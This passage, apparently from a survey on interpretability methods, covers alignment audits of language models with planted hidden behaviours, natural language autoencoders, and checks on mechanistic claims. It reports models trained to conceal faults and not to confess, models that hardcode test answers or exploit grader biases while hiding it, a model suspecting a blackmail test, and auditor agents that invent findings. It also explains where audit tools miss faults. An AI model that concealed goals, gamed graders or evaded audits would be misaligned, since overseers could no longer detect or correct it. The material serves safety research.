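The plain probes succeeded, so the activations did contain the information, and the dictionary had either lost it or divided it badly. Researchers with labelled examples could narrow down the cause by training one probe on the dictionary's reconstruction and another on the residual. If only the residual probe works, the dictionary has lost the information, and better feature labels won't help.

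*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports similar results on a range of datasets. SAE-based probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Goodfire objects that such tests mostly used clean labels and test data much like the training data, so they may underestimate what SAEs can do in practice. This objection applies less to Google DeepMind's test, which used new jailbreaks.

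Google DeepMind went on to recommend SAEs for open-ended discovery, which probing tests don't measure.

### Auditing models with planted faults

AuditBench partly measures it, because the auditor doesn't know which fault it is looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each one in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The more effective way, KTO, used confessions as examples of what not to say. The combinations produced 56 models.

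The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the audited model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, such as the openings of documents for the audited model to complete. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the audited model.

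The five tools that used the model's internals were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The table compares their average success rate with that of chat alone.

| How the researchers planted the fault | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | Roughly 0 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
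| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

Steering models towards honesty lowers these averages. It often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. The other four tools averaged about 3 points above chat alone, but SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

The SAE tool could have missed a fault in three ways. Its dictionary came from the unmodified Llama and had not been trained on the planted behaviours. The activations came from 50 general questions, which may not trigger a behaviour that appears only in special situations. To reduce noise, a language model also discarded token positions where the active latents had no common theme, which could hide a fault that the dictionary had split among latents with unrelated labels.

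In other cases the tool found evidence but the agent didn't use it. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE tool listed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Better units would not prevent this kind of false negative, although better agents might.

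The audit of the model that opposed AI regulation went much better. The auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE tool, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two of the tools that only write prompts. The latents helped, but the auditor could have found the bias without them.

Activation oracles learn to answer questions about activations from examples where researchers know the answer. Agents did better with them than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, which made them one of the two strongest internal tools, but they brought no clear gain across the whole benchmark. On the hardest models, which learned the behaviour from conversations and had KTO training, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

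An oracle has no fixed list of latents, but someone has to ask it the right question. The question can also prompt a false answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question changed their scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, its output was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

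### Turning activations into sentences

The *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs neither a dictionary nor a question. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation vector and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of text. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

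- The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a text z about it.
- The *reconstructor* reads only z and produces a vector AR(z).

Training tries to minimise the average reconstruction error:

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns to predict h from the texts. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that let the reconstructor predict h more accurately.

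An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the team first gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and trained both models on its answers. Explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training, so the NLA has a residual too. Its vocabulary comes partly from Claude's guesses about what language models represent, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

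The loss does not require the texts to be true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the texts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Another experiment tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model's behaviour. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions offered a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The NLA's text mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the text described something the model was using. However,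 the original behaviour was fragile and didn't recur when the team used Anthropic's public service.

Free text can express an idea for which a dictionary has no entry. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA's texts from long before the reply began suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language.

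The same freedom lets the verbaliser invent things. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its statements were more reliable when they concerned a passage's theme rather than its details, and when it repeated them at several nearby tokens. But they could check only statements about the passage. A statement that the model suspects it is being tested may be just as unreliable, and it can't be checked against the text.

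### An audit that depended on a missing unit

The team also gave NLAs to agents auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, the automated graders used to train language models. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

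Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA. Without one, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The SAE in this experiment was missing a unit. The team had trained it on general text that did not mention the study. Agents used it to find latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but found none for the idea that graders have known biases. In earlier research, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data, which included the invented documents. So an SAE revealed the motive only if its training data already described it.

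The NLA's training text didn't mention the study either, but both of its parts began as copies of the faulty model, which had been trained on text about the study. The verbaliser's output may therefore reflect that earlier training as well as the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the fault, but it makes the output weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

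The choice of layer also mattered. The team used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located latents for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier research could easily have picked the wrong layer.

Even the successful agents missed the motive at least 85% of the time. In the hypothetical case, a clean report from an audit with 15% recall would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to only 8.6%.

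NLAs also missed suspicions that the model had openly written. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test in more responses than the NLA's texts indicated. The team had examined only 50 tokens from responses that were thousands of tokens long, and even tokens next to the written suspicion had texts that didn't mention it. Examining every token would take a lot of compute, since the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation.

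On other tests, the NLA detected suspicions that the model had not written down. Anthropic reports signs that the model suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

### Comparing neurons before and after finetuning

The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead use the model's own MLP neurons, which need no additional training. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

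A Claude agent or a simple search program picks the neurons for a concept, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readouts. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that a plain probe is hard to beat when labelled examples are available.

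Shone and Dunlap audit a finetuned model by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison highlights whatever finetuning changed, so the auditor doesn't have to suspect a particular behaviour beforehand. They applied it to models with planted backdoors that make them misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. They also applied it to models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and to models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

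They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. An auditor who only asked the models questions might have passed them, so in this case examining their internals helped expose a false negative.

Using neurons as the units removes one of the four causes of false negatives, because together they account exactly for what an MLP block adds to the residual stream. A wrong description can still mislead the auditor, and a behaviour that depends on hundreds of neurons is an extreme case of splitting. Attention heads need a separate analysis. Comparing two versions of a model can't reveal a fault that was already in the original. An NLA could reveal such a fault, but only if the auditor reads the right activation.

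### Faults that nobody planted

When an auditor misses a planted fault, researchers know it is a false negative. When it finds one, they learn less about whether it would find faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow finetuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while an accidental fault might be more diffuse. The way researchers plant a fault can also favour a particular tool. Prompting models to complete documents exposed more than 80% of the faults planted with documents, but was far less useful for those planted with conversations. However, a model trained not to confess could be harder to audit than one with an accidental fault. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones.

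AuditBench's success rates are also not the recall in the hypothetical calculation, because an auditor of a real model has to decide whether there is a fault at all. AuditBench's agent knows that each model has a planted behaviour and must submit guesses, so it cannot report that a model has no fault.

Some methods work only because researchers know what they planted. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction based on general questions from an earlier Anthropic study worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user who feared a backdoor would not know its trigger.

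Training auditors on planted faults creates another problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for alarming findings or for identifying planted behaviours, and it learned to invent findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. But if one of those models had a real fault that nobody knew about, the training could teach the auditor to ignore it.

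Researchers can also study faults that nobody planted, such as reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy its grader without doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect this signal. These probes can help monitor a known fault, but an auditor also needs to find unknown ones.

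A closer test would use old models whose accidental faults were discovered only later, such as the early versions of Opus 4.6 that switched languages. An agent would audit such a model without hints, using tools made before anyone noticed the fault. The agent would also have to predate the published reports, because its training data might otherwise include them.

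## Checks on a mechanistic claim that do not assume features

Audits of old models would show whether an agent can find a real fault, but not whether it explains the fault correctly. To test an explanation, researchers need checks that would give a different result if the explanation used the wrong units.

Some checks assume more than others. To predict behaviour on new inputs, a researcher only has to work out what the explanation implies. Testing an explanation with an edit also requires a way to change one unit without disturbing the rest. Causal scrubbing requires a complete map from the explanation to the network, and a compact proof requires an exact definition of the behaviour as well. Networks built with a known mechanism give the clearest results, but those results apply to ordinary networks only if the two kinds of network work alike.

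### Predictions about new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a good explanation predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. In their example, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two answers, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which variables found in a language model helped to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

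The prediction should also beat one made without looking inside the model. Suppose, in a made-up example, that an agent's units predict 88% of a model's refusals on new prompts, and a simple classifier that reads only the prompts predicts 87%. This is little evidence for the units, because almost anything that tracks the prompt's topic would do as well. The prompts where the two predictions differ are the most informative. This comparison matters in practice because the best AuditBench tools only wrote prompts.

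Wrong units can pass a test on new inputs if those inputs contain only combinations the dictionary already covers. For example, latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" predict which squares and circles a network will classify as blue, but unlike a separate unit for blue, they don't predict how it will classify a blue triangle.

### Predictions after an edit

Editing a model's internals can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on every ordinary input. Before the edit, the researcher should state what will change, by how much, and what will stay the same. Anthropic's account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly implied that an edit would change the answer, but the implied answer was 92 and the model output 91.

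Published work on SAE latents rarely states what results would count against its claims, according to the Mechanistic Validity website's *Case Study*. For a "deception" latent, *Case Study* suggests two such results: steering with the latent doesn't increase deception, or a dictionary trained from another seed has no similar latent. It adds that steering often uses five to ten times a latent's typical activity, and that researchers seldom measure side effects. An effect at that strength is weak evidence of what the latent does normally.

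Wrong units can also steer a model, so a better test is an edit whose expected result depends on which units are right. For example, one could take the change that turns a blue square red and check whether it also turns a blue circle red.

### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed *causal scrubbing* in 2022 to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes down which part of the network performs each step, and which inputs should be interchangeable at that step. A program then replaces each part's activations with those from a random input that the explanation treats as equivalent. For parts that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform the task about as well as before.

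Suppose a network names the colour of an object, and the explanation is that one attention head carries the colour and the other heads are irrelevant. To test this on a blue square, the program might replace that head's activations with those from a blue circle, and the other heads' activations with those from a red triangle. If the explanation is right, the network should still answer "blue". If another head carries the colour, the network will answer "red".

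Causal scrubbing penalises an explanation that leaves out a distinction the network uses, but not one that adds a distinction the network doesn't use. For example, if an explanation had a separate unit for every combination of colour and shape, the program could swap a blue square only with another blue square. The network's answer would stay the same, so the explanation would pass even though its units were wrong.

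One remedy is to count the units an explanation uses. With ten colours and ten shapes, an explanation needs 100 units if each combination has its own, but only 20 if each colour and each shape does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a formal framework that scores explanations on both faithfulness and complexity.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

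*Distributed alignment search*, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the mapping between explanation and network, which the researcher chooses in causal scrubbing. The researcher proposes an algorithm, then trains a rotation of the activation space to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates. To test the result, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one variable's coordinates from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm.

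A rotation does little calculation of its own, but a more flexible mapping can do a lot. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm can be matched to any network that meets a few conditions. The most important are that each layer's activations still identify the input and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly speaking, the mapping can then work out the algorithm's answer and pick an activation that makes the network output it, so the match can succeed even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

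They also trained such mappings. One matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, yet 100% of the swaps gave the answer the algorithm required.

Allowing only linear mappings would make the test stricter, since these came close to a perfect match only after the language model was fully trained. But it would also assume that networks represent variables linearly, which is part of what the test should settle. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an example about grammar to show that linear mappings can also mislead. The version below uses invented numbers.

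Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first records the subject's gender, and no later layer reads it. The second records whether the subject is singular or plural, and later layers write "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive. After "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", the activations are

man = (−1, −0.5), woman = (1, −0.5)

The network outputs "is" both times. A researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1) by copying the woman's position along it into the man's activations. This adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), so the network outputs "are". The opposite swap moves the woman to (0, −1.5), and the network still outputs "is". The network has no feature that makes the verb plural when the subject is female, but the swaps alone suggest that the diagonal holds one. This happens because the swap turns a difference that doesn't affect the output into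 a change along a direction that does. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*.

Nobody would believe this explanation of English grammar, but a spurious explanation of addition in Llama 3.1 8B is more plausible. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that models adding two-digit numbers use a variable that records whether to carry the one. If so, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found a direction that did well on this swap test.

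Two further results suggest that the model doesn't use the carry signal. Removing its two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This test alone is not conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts. The same method could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. *Parasite Features* speculates that a sparse autoencoder could merge a detecting direction and a steering direction into one latent in the same way.

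### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even without flexible mappings, many explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that "A or B" and "not both" are true, while another checks whether either "A without B" or "B without A" is true.

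In one network small enough to test every possible circuit, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. A separate search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, so results from networks trained on one simple task may overstate how many interpretations a circuit analysis usually allows. Researchers can't check this in a large language model by counting every circuit.

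Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that assume different entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Someone who only wants to control a model could likewise use any explanation that works. A safety auditor has more reason to care, because explanations that have matched on every test so far may give different predictions in untested situations.

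Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that fits it, and would choose between these algorithms by how well they predict new behaviour. The 2025 proof is compatible with this approach because it doesn't guarantee that a mapping will work on unseen inputs. But the new inputs must differ in kind from those used to train the mapping, since the mappings for random networks scored perfectly on held-out sentences of the same type.

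Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an alternative.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, score an explanation by the minimum accuracy it guarantees for the network. They turn the explanation into a program that calculates this minimum, assuming the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, but it will tend to produce a low one or require a long calculation.

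The test used 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it and copies what it attends to. Checking a model without looking inside it requires running all 64⁴, or about 17 million, sequences. Knowing its structure reduces the work. For example, the model must be right on a sequence of four different numbers if it is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers.

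| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network's internals | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| The network's division into three paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| The full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees when the explanation matched the network's weights more closely. Judging an explanation by proof length also penalises needless units, which causal scrubbing does not do. A proof that treats colour and shape separately can be shorter than one that checks every combination.

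However, a low guarantee doesn't refute an explanation. The 70.2% guarantee fell to 34.9% when the team bounded certain sums more crudely, although the explanation was the same. The calculation also has to treat small errors as adding up in the worst possible way unless someone can explain why they don't. In one case, the calculated limit on an error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself.

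*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can score a mechanistic explanation from any source, so in principle it could compare latents with neurons. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies it to a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents each reconstruct activations at many layers. On a 33-million-parameter language model, the guarantee for the whole model was worthless, but the guarantees for single MLP layers were usable.

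The proof also yields a test of whether latents act independently. For each neuron and token, the researchers kept only the latent with the most influence on that neuron. In one layer, an ordinary crosscoder kept 10% of its performance, while one trained to reduce interactions kept 63%. Up to a point, this training hardly affected reconstruction, so the test can distinguish dictionaries that reconstruct activations almost equally well.

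A more modest guarantee covers only inputs close to one example. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for example, which tokens receive the most attention under every small change to the input within a fixed range. Such a proof can expose a finding that depends on one exact input, but a wrong unit may also be stable throughout the range.

### Networks with a known mechanism

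Another approach is to test the method that produced a claim on networks whose mechanism is known. A compiler called Tracr turns short programs into transformers that carry out the same steps. Their weights look unlike those of trained networks, so InterpBench retrains them. Khan and colleagues, who took the networks for their own benchmark from InterpBench, explain that this training makes swaps inside the network have the same effects as swaps between the program's variables, and penalises any contribution from parts outside the circuit. The resulting weights are closer to those of ordinary trained networks.

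Researchers can count how often a method confidently reports units that the program doesn't contain, which they can't do for an ordinary model. But these benchmarks favor methods that treat whole heads and MLP blocks as units, because their designers assign variables to those parts. A fairer set would include networks that store a variable along a curve. The carry-the-one benchmark differs because its variable was only a hypothesis about an ordinary model.

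### Agents that check findings

AI agents can run many of these checks, and some already review other researchers' work. Bai and colleagues tested a system that checks a project's claims against its code and data. It can catch a wrong number, code that departs from the plan, or a conclusion that fails on new cases.

Rerunning a team's code is less likely to catch a wrong unit than an error in the code or the numbers. If a team reported the carry-the-one direction with correct code and accurate numbers, a rerun would confirm the result. The reviewer would have to notice that the team had not removed the direction or tried to change the answer by seven. Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for interpretability claims to be both reproducible and falsifiable, and rerunning code mainly helps with reproducibility.

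Agents still need help designing tests. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. These models more often failed later, because of incomplete test plans, faulty code or hypotheses they never resolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most reliable code, so a reviewing system could have one model design the tests and another run them.

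### One claim taken through the checks

Suppose an agent studies a medical chatbot's dictionary and reports that "these units detect medical advice". The units' labels score well, and better than shuffled labels. But the claim is too vague to refute, so the agent adds that the chatbot uses the units to decide whether to tell people to see a doctor.

A reviewing agent first reruns the work. The reported evidence fails if the scores change or if the original agent left out texts on which the units scored badly.

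The researchers next write three kinds of new input: requests for medical advice that contain no medical words ("My chest feels tight on the stairs, what should I do?"), medical text that gives no advice, such as a history of aspirin, and advice about car repairs. The detection claim is wrong if the units stay off for the first kind or respond just as strongly to the others. The researchers also train a classifier on the text alone. If the classifier predicts the chatbot's warnings as well as the agent does, the agent's successful predictions are not evidence that the chatbot relies on these units.

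The edits test whether "medical advice", like "blue square", combines two things the chatbot handles separately. The researchers find the change in activations that turns medical advice into legal advice, then apply it to medical text that contains no advice. If the chatbot now treats that text as legal, it probably handles topic and advice separately, so a combined unit is the wrong division. The researchers also switch the units off. If the warnings continue just as they do when random units are switched off, and no other part of the chatbot has taken over, the chatbot doesn't use these units to decide whether to warn.

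For causal scrubbing, the researchers take two prompts that differ only in whether they ask for medical advice. They give the units their activity from one prompt and the rest of the layer its activity from the other. The claim implies that whether the warning appears will depend on which prompt the units' activity came from. If it depends instead on which prompt the rest of the layer's activity came from, the claim is false.

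A compact proof isn't feasible for the whole chatbot, and nobody has an exact definition of medical advice. The researchers could still define a large set of prompts by combining lists of symptoms, ages and drugs, and try to prove a lower bound on how often one layer separates advice from other text. A low bound would be inconclusive. But if separate units for topic and advice gave a higher bound with a shorter proof, that would be strong evidence against the combined units.

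Finally, the researchers build a small network that stores topic and advice as separate variables, and give it to the same agent along with a dictionary trained the same way. If the agent confidently reports medical-advice units in this network too, its report about the chatbot deserves little trust.

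## The return to neurons in late 2026

Many of these checks work best when researchers have a second set of units to compare with the first. In late 2026, several researchers argued for using a network's own neurons, the oldest candidates. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that the field gave up on neurons because it misread the early evidence. If Cammarata is right, researchers can avoid the errors that dictionaries introduce by studying neurons directly.

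Cammarata helped build the case he now rejects. He worked with Chris Olah on early studies of circuits in image networks, and at OpenAI he started the 2023 project that used GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

### Rereading the early evidence

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in Inception v1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's interview with him. If so, the neuron responds to one thing, and it seemed to respond to two because people described the objects in the pictures rather than the shape.

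The essay also reconsiders a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in the same network in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Their article *Zoom In* used this circuit to introduce superposition. They thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. If so, some later neuron should read that particular combination, but Cammarata now reports that none does. This was the only such circuit the two showed, and he knows of no other with the right shape.

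This removes a well-known example of superposition but does not show that superposition is rare. Elhage and colleagues' small networks stored features along overlapping directions, so it can happen. How much of it occurs among the neurons of large networks remains an open question.

Cammarata also has a new explanation for why almost no neuron in the last layer of Inception v1 was easy to interpret. He says flaws in the architecture made the later layers "overflow", and weak interpretability tools made the result look worse. He trained a version with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

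Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks represent unrelated things with the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should do this most. He found that their neurons represented broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. This is good evidence that these networks don't group things arbitrarily, although it relies on his own judgement of what is legible, and language models may behave differently.

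### How one neuron acquires several jobs

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron acquires new uses close to its existing ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training would find two apparently unrelated patterns.

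Under superposition, a network could have combined its concepts in many other ways that worked almost equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's concepts is little help in predicting the others. Under recursive generalization, each new use of a neuron grew out of an earlier one, and researchers can trace the steps in copies of the model saved during training. Cammarata retrained the original Inception v1 architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, and these also spread into neighbouring concepts.

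A language model could probably invent a chain of associations between almost any two concepts, so a plausible chain is weak evidence by itself. The order of events during training is better evidence, because "do it yourself" should not appear before "diy". Researchers could also ask an agent to link randomly chosen pairs of concepts and count how often it produces an equally convincing chain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives in this way.

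### Where the 90% comes from

The essay's best-known number is about neuron *poles*. Most current language models use gated neurons, which are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons described at the start. If x is the activation vector entering the MLP block, a gated neuron's activity is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream. Training sets the vectors g, u and w. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Suppose g · x is 4, so the gate is open and SiLU gives 3.9. If u · x is 3, the activity is about 12, and if u · x is −3, it is about −12. The neuron then pushes the residual stream either along w or in the opposite direction. Different texts can produce the two signs, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole.

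Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic*, and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. The percentages also depend on the tool. An automated analysis attributed some "unrelated jobs" to the *Titanic* neuron, but closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata says he kept an overall number because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he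 advises against relying on it too heavily.

Earlier estimates were far lower. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a human rater gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by OpenAI's most generous measure in 2023. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves. Researchers could find out by applying the new tools and criteria to the old models.

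Even a small unexplained share can matter to a safety auditor. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2–4% are unexplained, 40,000 to 80,000 poles have no explanation.

### Goodfire's measurements

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each MLP block in such a model consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

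The Goodfire team named three results that would have counted against neurons and designed experiments to look for each. Individual neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, and the meaningful units might instead be clusters, directions or curved surfaces. Neurons might respond strongly to such varied texts that no short description fits. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

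They began by switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass through the model, which raised its prediction loss by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0 (an invented figure), it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability the model gives the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. On ordinary text, the model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations.

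But an average can hide a serious failure on rare inputs. If the whole rise came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would go up by 5.8, making the correct answer about 330 times less likely.

The team next studied what each neuron does in different contexts. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and how it affected later neurons. They grouped similar patterns into *modes*. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

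This is better evidence than a list of similar-looking texts because it takes into account how the network uses a neuron's output. But the number of modes depends on how alike two patterns must be to count as one. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept.

Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The team gave these descriptions to another language model and used three tests:

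- *Detection*: it predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation*: it predicted strong activity token by token, and putting these predictions into the network recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
- *Writing*: it wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

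The detection test is the easiest. Random passages would rarely show that a description is too broad, such as "states in the western US" for the Colorado neuron, as with the label "the years 2000 and 2001".

In the simulation test, suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 10 units, of which at most 8 can be restored. A score of 73% means that the predicted activity restores about 5.8 of those 8 units. The test covers only strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. It is still more demanding than detection, because a vague description would predict the wrong strengths or the wrong tokens.

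The writing test could also have failed if the descriptions had been wrong. Its weakness is that unusually strong activity may not represent what the neuron does on normal text.

### Random directions as a control

A method that finds neat descriptions for neurons might find them for anything, so Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines. For each one, they assign a random weight to every neuron in a layer and treat the weighted sum as if it were a unit.

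If neurons are natural units, these sums should be much harder to explain. An equal mixture of the Colorado and *Titanic* neurons would respond to both subjects, so its description would have to mention both. Nobody could write a description of a mixture of a thousand neurons. If random directions had as few modes as neurons and equally accurate descriptions, the good results for neurons would reflect the method and not the network. The size of the gap between neurons and random directions is therefore more informative than the 95% or 73% alone.

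Even if neurons beat random directions, that would not show they are the best units, since a good dictionary should beat random directions too. A fairer test would give agents equal budgets to describe a layer's neurons and its transcoder latents, then compare how much of the layer's effect each set of descriptions restores.

### Do judged descriptions still go in a circle?

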